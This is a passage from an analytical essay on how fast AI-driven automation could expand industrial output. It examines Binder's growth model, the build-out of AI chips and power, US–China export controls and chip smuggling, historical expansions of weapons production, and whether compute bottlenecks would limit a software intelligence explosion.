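A maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and today's economy has far too little heavy industry. Machinery is 1.1 percent of US output, but it would be 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Primary metals would rise from 0.6 percent to nearly 7 percent, and construction from about 5 percent to almost 20 percent.

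The toy economy has the same problem if it starts with 80 machines in the mills and 20 in the workshops, and nobody can move them. The workshops can build only 40 machines a year at first, so growth starts at 0.4 a year instead of 1 and speeds up as new machines go into the workshops.

Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* first treats automated production as a problem of investment. Suppose investors put a fraction s of the economy's yearly output Y into a fully automated sector that grows at rate g. After t years that sector's capital is (sY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1). The exponential soon matters much more than s. Total output doubles in about five years if investors put in 13 percent of output, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 percent. A small group with very little of the world's money would therefore be only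 about seven years behind a whole country that had redirected its investment.

Binder then models the change industry by industry, with 71 industries and no fall in anyone's consumption. Machinery and metals double within months, because there is so little of either to begin with. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries, since it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. He uses it as the best single measure of the economy's size:

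| Electricity and other utilities | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's output | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times leave out construction delays. With a six-month delay and half of output reinvested, plants running around the clock need 4.3 years to double electricity output and another 2.3 years to double it again. With a one-year delay and 30 percent reinvested, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

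Reinvesting more than about 70 percent barely helps, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster. Stripping existing buildings and machines for parts saves a few months at most, because most of that capital is in use and much of the rest is housing. The model assumes consumption never falls below today's level, so it cannot be used to estimate how much time a government could save by cutting living standards.

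These years are the best evidence in the series that physical limits leave a rival time to respond. But electricity output may be the wrong measure to watch, because weapons need machinery and metal, which grow first. A state that wanted arms more than growth could presumably divert both to weapons long before its electricity output had doubled.

The model also assumes a planner who knows from the first day which industries to expand, whereas real investors might take a while to notice. Binder points out an error in the other direction too, because by the time AI can do all human work, firms will probably have built many of the robots and machine tools that his model starts without.

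### Factory delays, chips and old methods

Factories take time to build, and delays slow growth more in an economy that is growing faster. Suppose each new machine in the toy economy takes half a year to install. The machines starting work today were then built by the smaller stock of half a year ago, and the growth rate must satisfy g = e^(−g × delay). The rate falls from 1 to 0.70 a year, and the doubling time rises from eight months to a year. With a two-year delay, the doubling time is about 20 months, which is shorter than the delay because the workshops keep starting new machines while earlier ones are still being installed.

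In Binder's full model, an average delay of two years for buildings and six months for equipment cuts the maximum rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. Because builders use materials gradually, an average delay of two years means about four years of construction. That makes this a severe test, since most factories take one or two years to build, and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

The faster results in Part 3 also assume that firms spend no time on permits. They leave out waiting lists, on the grounds that a queue for turbines or transformers isn't part of the time it takes to build one. Ignoring queues makes sense for an economy that has grown the right mix of industries, but a country trying to expand this year would have to wait in them.

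Averages over whole industries can also hide a shortage of one essential product. A reader of Part 1 thought that advanced chips could well be the bottleneck, perhaps after the fourth doubling if not the first, because the industry is complex and its lead times are long. Binder doubted this because chips are a small share of the capital that growth requires and a larger industry can make up for long lead times. But he had not investigated in detail, and said he might have missed a bottleneck "hidden within a larger sector". Another reader suggested that only the most advanced chips would be hard to scale up. The input-output tables cannot settle this because they measure chips in dollars, and more dollars may not quickly buy more of the machines that print the smallest circuits.

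The opposite objection is that an automated economy would not keep using the methods of 2017. Binder agrees, and in Part 3 he raises his central estimate of the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He allows only methods that someone has already used. When labour is expensive, firms replace workers with machinery, so American industry now needs much more capital for each unit of output than it once did. With free labour, the maximum growth rate of the 1947 economy would have been more than twice that of the 2017 economy. If robot workers are cheap, a steel mill with fifty of them and fewer machines is a better investment than one with five workers.

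Binder therefore lets his model choose among methods from five different years for up to 97 products. When he uses only the products he can compare in physical units and leaves out what only human workers need, he gets a growth rate of 1.12 a year, which means a doubling in about seven months. This figure is safer than the higher ones, up to 1.84, which rely on less certain comparisons and on guesses about how flimsy equipment could be.

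### Tasks that resist automation

All of these rates assume that machines can do every task that production requires. Any exceptions could limit total output. The economists Jones and Tonetti model tasks as complements, which means that doing more of one does not make up for doing less of another, so the slowest tasks hold back the total. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the same pace, 87 percent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

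Binder replies that the workers whom machines replace could move to the tasks that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, then all of them together could support 20 times as much production before labour ran short. More generally, if a fraction f of the work needs people, output can grow by a factor of 1/f:

| Share of work that still needs people | Growth before labour runs short | Doublings |
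|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| 1 in 5 | 5-fold | 2.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 2-fold | 1 |

Binder expects AI to take over the last tasks by the time output has grown 20-fold. His reply is strong if little work remains and ordinary workers can learn it. But if only a few thousand specialists can do the remaining work, such as repairing the most advanced chipmaking tools, moving everyone else into it would not help for years.

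The two results are compatible because Jones and Tonetti froze automation at its 1950 level, when people still did much of the work, whereas Binder considers an economy that has automated 95 percent of it. Together they suggest that partial automation would produce a much smaller and briefer boom than the one in Binder's headline result. Services that people prefer to get from other people, such as babysitting, don't matter here, because factories can multiply without them.

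### Possible and likely

Most economists expect much less from AI. Binder cites an estimate by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 1 percent to US output over a decade. Binder thinks the estimate is so low because it is based on the assumption that AI will hardly improve on what it could do in 2023. He says forecasts of slow growth amount to predictions that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right.

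Economists who do assume full automation tend to agree with him about the direction. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can reproduce themselves, would "dramatically raise the growth rate". Automating research would speed this up, but might not be enough without automated production.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) is more cautious about explosive growth, which it defines as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent. Binder's economy would easily exceed that threshold if it reinvested everything, although he counts physical output and the definition uses official statistics. The paper warns against high confidence in predictions of such growth because they use growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen those models work. This warning applies less to Binder's tables, which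 describe real factories, than to the assumption that an economy could reorganise itself around such factories in a few years.

It is also unclear who would want so much machinery. One of Binder's readers asked who would buy a car every other day. Another answered that states might enter arms races, which can absorb any amount of production. If so, a fast build-up is most likely when governments already fear one another.

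Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at "about even". Binder gives no probability. He says nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and the four years he gives for a first doubling of electricity begin only after such AI has taken over production.

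## What production records show: chips, electricity and weapons

The doubling times in the last two sections are for hypothetical economies. Real industries have also grown very fast at times, when companies expected huge profits or governments were at war. Records of those booms show how fast people have expanded production so far, and what slowed them down when money was plentiful.

### How fast AI hardware has grown

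Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, listed about 500 systems that existed between 2019 and early 2025. They counted a system only if it stood on one campus, used chips suited to training AI, and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. They fitted a trend to the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Power needs doubled every year, and hardware costs grew almost as fast.

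Better chips account for about half of the growth in performance. The number of chips in a leading system and the speed of each chip both rose 1.6-fold a year, so the number of chips doubled only about every 18 months.

The record speed grew more slowly than the speeds of the leading group. In January 2019 Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had the most chips of any leading system, with 27,648. By March 2025 the largest system was Colossus, built by the AI company xAI with 200,000 chips. Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit, which means the record doubled about every 13 months. (A footnote in the paper gives Summit a speed ten times too high for its number of chips.) The trend line is steeper because Summit was far ahead of most other systems in 2019, so the rest of the top ten had more catching up to do.

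Growth at the largest sites has since sped up. Epoch AI measures their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated speed. The largest AI data centre in August 2024 had 80,000, and the largest in May 2026 had 760,000, so the record doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity doubled every ten months over a similar period.

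The largest AI data centers now go from empty land to operation in less than two years. xAI's Colossus 2 went from no working AI chips at the end of February 2025 to the equivalent of 280,000 H100s by October. Meta's Hyperion has been slower. Epoch AI expects it to still have no working chips in December 2026 but to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028.

The world total is a better measure of build-up than the record for a single site, because a bigger record might only mean that companies are putting more of their chips in one place. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, a doubling time of under eight months.

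Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. The total stock grew a little faster than these additions in 2025 because it included so little old hardware. If additions keep doubling every nine months, the stock's growth will eventually slow to the same rate.

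According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure for agents includes memory and the links between chips, which have improved faster than calculation speed. A rival that counted only chips, or even calculations per second, would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.

New designs can also make output jump. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, rose by 65 percent. The computing power it shipped doubled, because the newer chips were more powerful.

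### Chips or electricity?

Researchers disagree about what limits the build-out, but two analyses point to power. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* that power supply, not chip supply, now determines how quickly anyone can deploy new AI compute. It blames slow grid connections, permits, and shortages of transformers and switchgear, but does not say how long any of these delays last. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint by 2030. If current trends continue, the leading supercomputer would then need 9 gigawatts (GW), about the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any industrial site uses today.

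Epoch AI says that demand for AI chips continues to outstrip supply. Its *AI chip components documentation* treats three parts of the supply chain as separate possible bottlenecks: the processor, the packaging that joins it to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked memory chips, and the processor would sit idle without it because ordinary memory cannot deliver data fast enough.

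The bottleneck has moved at least once. In 2023, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, could not package them fast enough. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had chips it could not plug in, because it lacked buildings with power. Memory was also tight by then, and SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), had already sold its entire 2026 output.

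Lead times look worse for electricity than for data centres:

- **Chip plants** take several years. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. The company blamed part of the delay on a shortage of workers who could install the equipment.
- **Gas turbines** had an order book that stretched into 2029 at GE Vernova, one of the main suppliers, by the end of 2025.
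- **Large transformers** took about two and a half years to arrive in the United States in 2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.
- **Grid connections** for new US power plants are slower still. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical plant completed in 2023 had asked for its connection about five years earlier.

If every new data centre had to join all of these queues, the power record could not have doubled every ten months. Companies have avoided some of the queues by installing gas turbines on site, using existing grid connections and ordering equipment early. They can also split a training run across several sites, which Pilz and colleagues expect to become more common. A long queue therefore slows a newcomer but may not slow a leader that joined it three years ago.

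In late 2026, chips and their memory seem to limit the world's total computing power more than electricity does, though electricity is often the tighter limit at individual American sites. Customers would be unlikely to keep buying 2.5 times as much computing power each year if they could not use most of it. This evidence is indirect, because sales records count a chip when someone buys it, even if it then sits in a warehouse. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in added computing power has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

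Power will probably become a tighter limit if growth continues. The chips sold by January 2026 needed more than 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If that figure doubled every year, AI chips would need another 10 GW in 2026, 20 in 2027, 40 in 2028 and 80 in 2029. The United States added about 49 GW of generating capacity in 2024, and much of that was solar, which produces nothing at night.

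Data centres' total electricity use has grown far more slowly than AI compute. Berkeley Lab estimates that American data centres used 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 and 176 in 2023, a rate that doubles use about every four years. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, and that their use had grown about 12 percent a year over the previous five years. Most of that electricity ran ordinary computing, so AI could expand for a while by taking a larger share of the power data centres already had.

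None of these delays comes from a lack of raw materials. Rakesh Kumar, who has worked in the chip industry for more than two decades, explains in an interview that chip shortages recur because demand fluctuates and new plants are expensive. In *The Endless Chip War*, Kumar (2026) says that manufacturers therefore expand cautiously and run short when demand surges, as they did during the personal computer boom of 1994–95. A government could remove much of that caution by guaranteeing to buy the output, but the new plants would still take years to build.

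Money may run short before materials do. According to Epoch AI, American spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking rose from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected capital spending by five of the largest technology companies to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In its case study of Anthropic, however, it concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

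### The United States and China

China generates much more electricity than the United States but has far fewer AI chips. At the end of 2024 it had about 3,350 GW of generating capacity, according to its National Energy Administration, while the United States had roughly 1,300 GW. China added about 430 GW that year, nearly nine times as much as the United States. More than four-fifths of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, so the gap in usable energy is smaller than the gap in capacity, but still large.

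The United States leads China in AI chips. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips made in China. Pilz and colleagues found a similar split of 75 and 15 percent among the supercomputers in their list. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that figures for verified Chinese systems are lower bounds because little public information exists.

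The gap in new production is wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Each Huawei chip is also rated at about a seventh of the computing performance of an Nvidia chip. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei, it would be only 6 percent.

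If output doubles every nine months, the formula in the first section converts a 25-fold lead into a lead of about three and a half years on the same growth path.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how far electricity can make up for weak chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The worldwide average, based on the figures above (10 GW for 15 million), is about 0.7 kilowatts. Horinger uses roughly three times as much electricity for the same rated computing, and China can supply the extra power. But the site has only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI projects that it will have just 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

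### How export controls divide a shortage

Since October 2022 the United States has banned the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and it also restricts exports of the machines that make such chips. American companies can still buy from TSMC and from Korean memory makers, while Chinese companies have to rely much more on what China can produce. Without these controls, a worldwide shortage of AI chips would raise prices for everyone, and a Chinese company with enough money could outbid an American one.

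The result is that memory limits Huawei far more tightly than it limits Nvidia. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's likely production in 2026 shows what the company is doing about it:

| Source of memory | Chips, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is easier to make in China | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled, or smuggled in during 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

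Only about one chip in six depends on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half use a substitute, which suits the part of running a model that needs more arithmetic and less memory traffic. Epoch AI expects the old stockpile to run out this year. The exact mix is uncertain, but it shows that producers can get around a physical limit by using substitutes or, until supplies run out, by stockpiling.

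More Chinese memory would not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures implies that Huawei, using only Chinese memory, would still produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows because SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own before 2030.

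CSIS is less confident that controls will keep working. It argues that if China builds up its own chip industry, the controls will make training more expensive but won't prevent it, because developers can use larger clusters of weaker chips. Horinger is an early example, and China has enough electricity to sustain this approach for a long time. For now, though, China is short of both weak and advanced chips, so the argument looks stronger for the 2030s than for a race that ends before then.

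The US government can also change the limit by revising its export rules. Business Today's *Three affairs, one resignation*, a 2026 article on a change of leadership at Nvidia, describes recent changes. The government banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the faster H200, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

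The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this estimate. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so Huawei would need more than three years at its 2026 production rate to match those exports.

The Council also said that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That claim looks exaggerated. On Epoch AI's numbers, a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. If Nvidia's output then grew 2.5-fold, Huawei would need about 33 times its present output to reach half.

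### Where the controls leak

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total AI compute. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would account for most of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing outside China, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It then multiplied the number of dealers inside China by the amount each seemed to sell. The two medians were 530,000 and 700,000. Their similarity gives some support to the estimate, but the two sets of evidence include some of the same chips, and the first method depends heavily on a guess that investigators find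 about a quarter of all smuggling.

Trade records also suggest that servers are being smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling, though it could have other causes. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records and thinks its count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low.

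A Chinese company can also use chips abroad instead of bringing them into China. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was looking into the matter. Renting computers abroad is generally legal under current US rules, and Epoch AI leaves it out of the smuggling estimate.

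Legal sales to Chinese companies have continued. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, about 8 percent of the total. A customer may keep its servers outside the country where it is headquartered, so this figure does not measure how many chips reached China.

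Smuggling reduces China's chip disadvantage but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China produces in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Smuggling finished chips is more useful because they need no further manufacturing. Smugglers had probably brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by 2025, which is three-quarters of what Huawei will make in 2026.

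### Weapons

The United States built about 2,100 military aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944. Output roughly tripled in 1940 and again in 1941, when it reached about 19,000. It rose to 48,000 in 1942 and 86,000 in 1943, but growth slowed to about 12% in 1944. These totals understate the expansion, because the average aircraft also became much heavier.

At first the manufacturers mainly lacked orders. French and British purchases paid for some of the early expansion, and in May 1940 President Roosevelt asked for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. Machine tools and aluminium then ran short, followed by workers. Ford started building its huge bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in 1941 but did not reach full production until 1944, partly because it struggled to find, house and keep enough workers. Growth in aircraft production nearly halted in 1944 because the armed forces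 already had most of the aircraft they needed.

Production of artillery shells has grown much more slowly in recent years. The US Army was getting about 14,400 standard 155 mm shells a month before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and about 40,000 a month by autumn 2024. It missed its target of 100,000 a month for late 2025. The European Union promised Ukraine a million shells in the year to March 2024 and delivered about half.

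Shell production was limited at first by low demand and a lack of long-term contracts, even though steel was available. Western armies had ordered few shells for decades, and manufacturers wanted long contracts before they would build new production lines. Then explosives ran short. The United States had stopped making TNT in 1986, and the Army did not award a contract for a new TNT plant until November 2024.

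Ukraine's drone industry grew far faster, from a few thousand drones in 2022 to, according to the Ukrainian government, about 2.2 million in 2024. Small workshops can assemble a cheap attack drone from motors, cameras and circuit boards made for the civilian market, mostly in China. Ukrainian officials have often said that their manufacturers could make more than the state can afford. So money has been the main limit, though China could create a physical limit by cutting off the parts.

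Missile interceptors are the hardest of these weapons to replace. US forces reportedly fired between 100 and 150 THAAD interceptors, which destroy ballistic missiles high in the atmosphere, during twelve days of fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025. That may have been a quarter of the American stock. The Pentagon's budget for that year paid for only 12 new ones, although the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, says it can make 96 a year. Replacing 100 interceptors would take more than eight years at the budgeted rate, or about one year at the factory's rate plus the long wait between an order and the first delivery.

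Weapons production takes time to increase, even after orders are placed. Lockheed delivered about 620 of its most advanced Patriot interceptors in 2025, up from about 500 the year before. In January 2026 it agreed with the Pentagon on a seven-year plan to raise production to about 2,000 a year. The added output could matter a great deal in a long war or an arms race, but in a twelve-day crisis both sides have to fight with the weapons they already have.

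### Comparing the records

The doubling times below assume steady growth between the two dates.

| What grew | Start | End | Doubling time | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the largest AI supercomputer | 27,648 (January 2019) | 200,000 (March 2025) | 26 months | Little commercial demand at first, then chip supply |
| Largest AI data centre, in H100-equivalents | 80,000 (August 2024) | 760,000 (May 2026) | 7 months | Chips and buildings with power |
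| World stock of AI compute, in H100-equivalents | About 5 million (end of 2024) | About 15 million (end of 2025) | 8 months | Chips, packaging and memory |
| US data-centre electricity use, per year | 76 TWh (2018) | 176 TWh (2023) | 4 years | More efficient computers reduced the need, then grid delays |
| China's generating capacity | 2,920 GW (end of 2023) | 3,350 GW (end of 2024) | 5 years | Demand, and the grid's ability to absorb solar and wind |
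| US military aircraft, per year | 2,100 (1939) | 96,000 (1944) | 11 months | Orders, then machine tools, aluminium and workers |
| US 155 mm shells, per month | 14,400 (early 2022) | 40,000 (autumn 2024) | 21 months | Orders, then explosives |
| Ukrainian drones, per year | A few thousand (2022) | 2.2 million (2024) | About 3 months | Money and imported parts |
| Advanced Patriot interceptors, per year | 500 (2024) | 620 (2025) | 3 years | Contracts, rocket motors and guidance parts |

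Several of these expansions matched or exceeded the yearly doubling that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy. This makes his figure easier to believe for a single industry that a country badly wants to expand. Electricity expands slowly in both the table and his model.

A single industry can grow by taking workers, materials and money from other industries. American carmakers stopped making civilian cars in early 1942 and switched to weapons. AI companies have bought chips, turbines and grid connections that other customers also wanted. A whole economy can't grow this way, because there are no other industries to draw from. AI investment is 1.4 percent of American GDP, and if GDP stayed the same size, that share could double only about six times before reaching 100 percent.

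The rows for AI compute and generating capacity count what exists, while the weapons rows count what factories made in a year or a month. An air force can keep growing after production levels off, as America's did in 1944, or shrink while production rises if it loses aircraft faster than it receives them. So readers can infer very little from the interceptor row about how many interceptors are ready to fire.

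All of these expansions needed human labour, and some needed a great deal. The American aircraft industry grew from about 60,000 workers in 1939 to about 2 million in 1943. Robots that could do those jobs would remove the need to recruit, train and house so many people, so an automated industry might expand faster than the aircraft industry did. It might also expand more slowly, because robots may be slow to learn the skills of the workers TSMC lacked in Arizona.

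The drone record is the easiest to misread because production started from almost nothing. Ukraine said it bought about 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. Even if it met that target, the doubling time for purchases would have risen from about three months to nearly eight. A rival's first robot factories could likewise double every few weeks while they were too small to affect a war, then slow down well before they were large enough to do so.

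## Whether compute limits the speed of AI research

All of those expansions needed more of something physical, such as aluminium, explosives or memory chips. A software intelligence explosion would not, because better algorithms let a company do more research with the chips it already owns. That research could improve the algorithms further, so progress could keep speeding up.

Better algorithms already save a great deal of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. In a project to train a small model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, according to The Decoder.

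METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1 percent gain in that project took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to improve an already fast version of the program, and they added little. This was a small test, since human work costs roughly $2,500 per percentage point and $10,000 would buy only about a 4 percent gain.

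### Harder ideas and scarce experiments

Software improvements tend to get harder to find. For AI researchers to keep accelerating their own progress, each doubling of research effort has to more than double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run more than twice as many AI researchers, and the next round goes faster. If efficiency less than doubles, each round takes longer than the one before.

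*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. They include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Software progress may therefore be just fast enough to sustain itself, if it depends only on researchers.

The main objection is that researchers need experiments to tell whether a new training method works, and experiments need compute. Epoch AI estimates that only 10 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of its products, and the rest went to experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might write excellent code but have to wait to test it.

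### The constant-elasticity model

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The number α sets how much compute matters, and ρ sets how easily labour can replace it. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ).

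When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If compute stays at 1, the speed of progress therefore approaches α^(1/ρ) but cannot exceed it. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, for example, unlimited labour only doubles the speed of progress.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up if α = 1/2 | Maximum speed-up if α = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times | 2.8 times |
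| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |
| 0 | 1 | No maximum | No maximum |

A small change in ρ greatly changes the maximum speed-up, and nobody has measured ρ well for AI research. The usual value of α, 1/2, is also an assumption. A company that spends efficiently should divide its research budget between compute and labour roughly in proportion to α and 1−α. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. That would put α nearer to two-thirds, which at ρ = −0.2 would cut the maximum speed-up by three-quarters.

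The ceiling slows progress much less when the increase in labour is small. With α = 1/2 and ten times as much labour, progress is 2.8 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 times as fast at ρ = 0. With 100,000 times as much labour, it is 20 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 316 times as fast at ρ = 0.

### Davidson's case that the bottleneck is weak

Epoch AI has used this model to argue that a software explosion would soon stall. It took an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing, which means ρ is about −0.4 and progress could never be more than about six times as fast as today. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

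Davidson gives several reasons to distrust estimates borrowed from factories. Factory studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find that labour and capital replace each other more easily, because firms have time to reorganise. And the factory studies measure only the effect of adding workers, while AI systems doing research would also become smarter and faster. In a survey Davidson mentions, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

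Davidson also argues that experiments are the scarce input, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, which keep getting bigger. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past ten years. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has therefore fallen, yet algorithms kept improving.

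This reply is good, but there is evidence on the other side. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. Gundlach's team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that work better at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else. If most new algorithms help only in bigger training runs, a company whose compute stopped growing might find far fewer useful ones. Cunningham and colleagues offer the less worrying explanation that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute.

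Davidson's weakest argument is that a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold is implausible. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, such as running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping bad ones early. These ideas are sensible, but nobody has tried them with nearly that much labour.

He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software efficiency will rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. This definition of an explosion is demanding, since a 100,000-fold gain would take ten and a half years at today's pace if algorithms now improve about threefold a year, the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use. Achieving it in one year requires ρ above about −0.3 if α is 1/2, or above about −0.17 if α is 2/3, and even then diminishing returns could prevent it. A smaller explosion could still matter a great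 deal to a rival, since a sixfold speed-up for one year would put the leader five years further ahead of anyone who kept to the old pace.

### What laboratory data show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to try to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, compute prices and compute use for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year.

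Their method estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from how companies respond to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies raise compute per employee by more than 1 percent when the relative price of compute falls by 1 percent, the elasticity is above 1 and the two are substitutes; if they raise it by less, the two are complements.

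The first version of the analysis gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean there is no ceiling. The second gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because they measure compute differently. In both, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. The first version uses raw compute, which was getting cheaper, so companies appear to have been replacing expensive people with cheap chips. The second uses the number of near-frontier experiments, each of which was getting more expensive because the leading models were growing so fast. In that version, companies seem to have kept paying more for experiments because they could not do without them.

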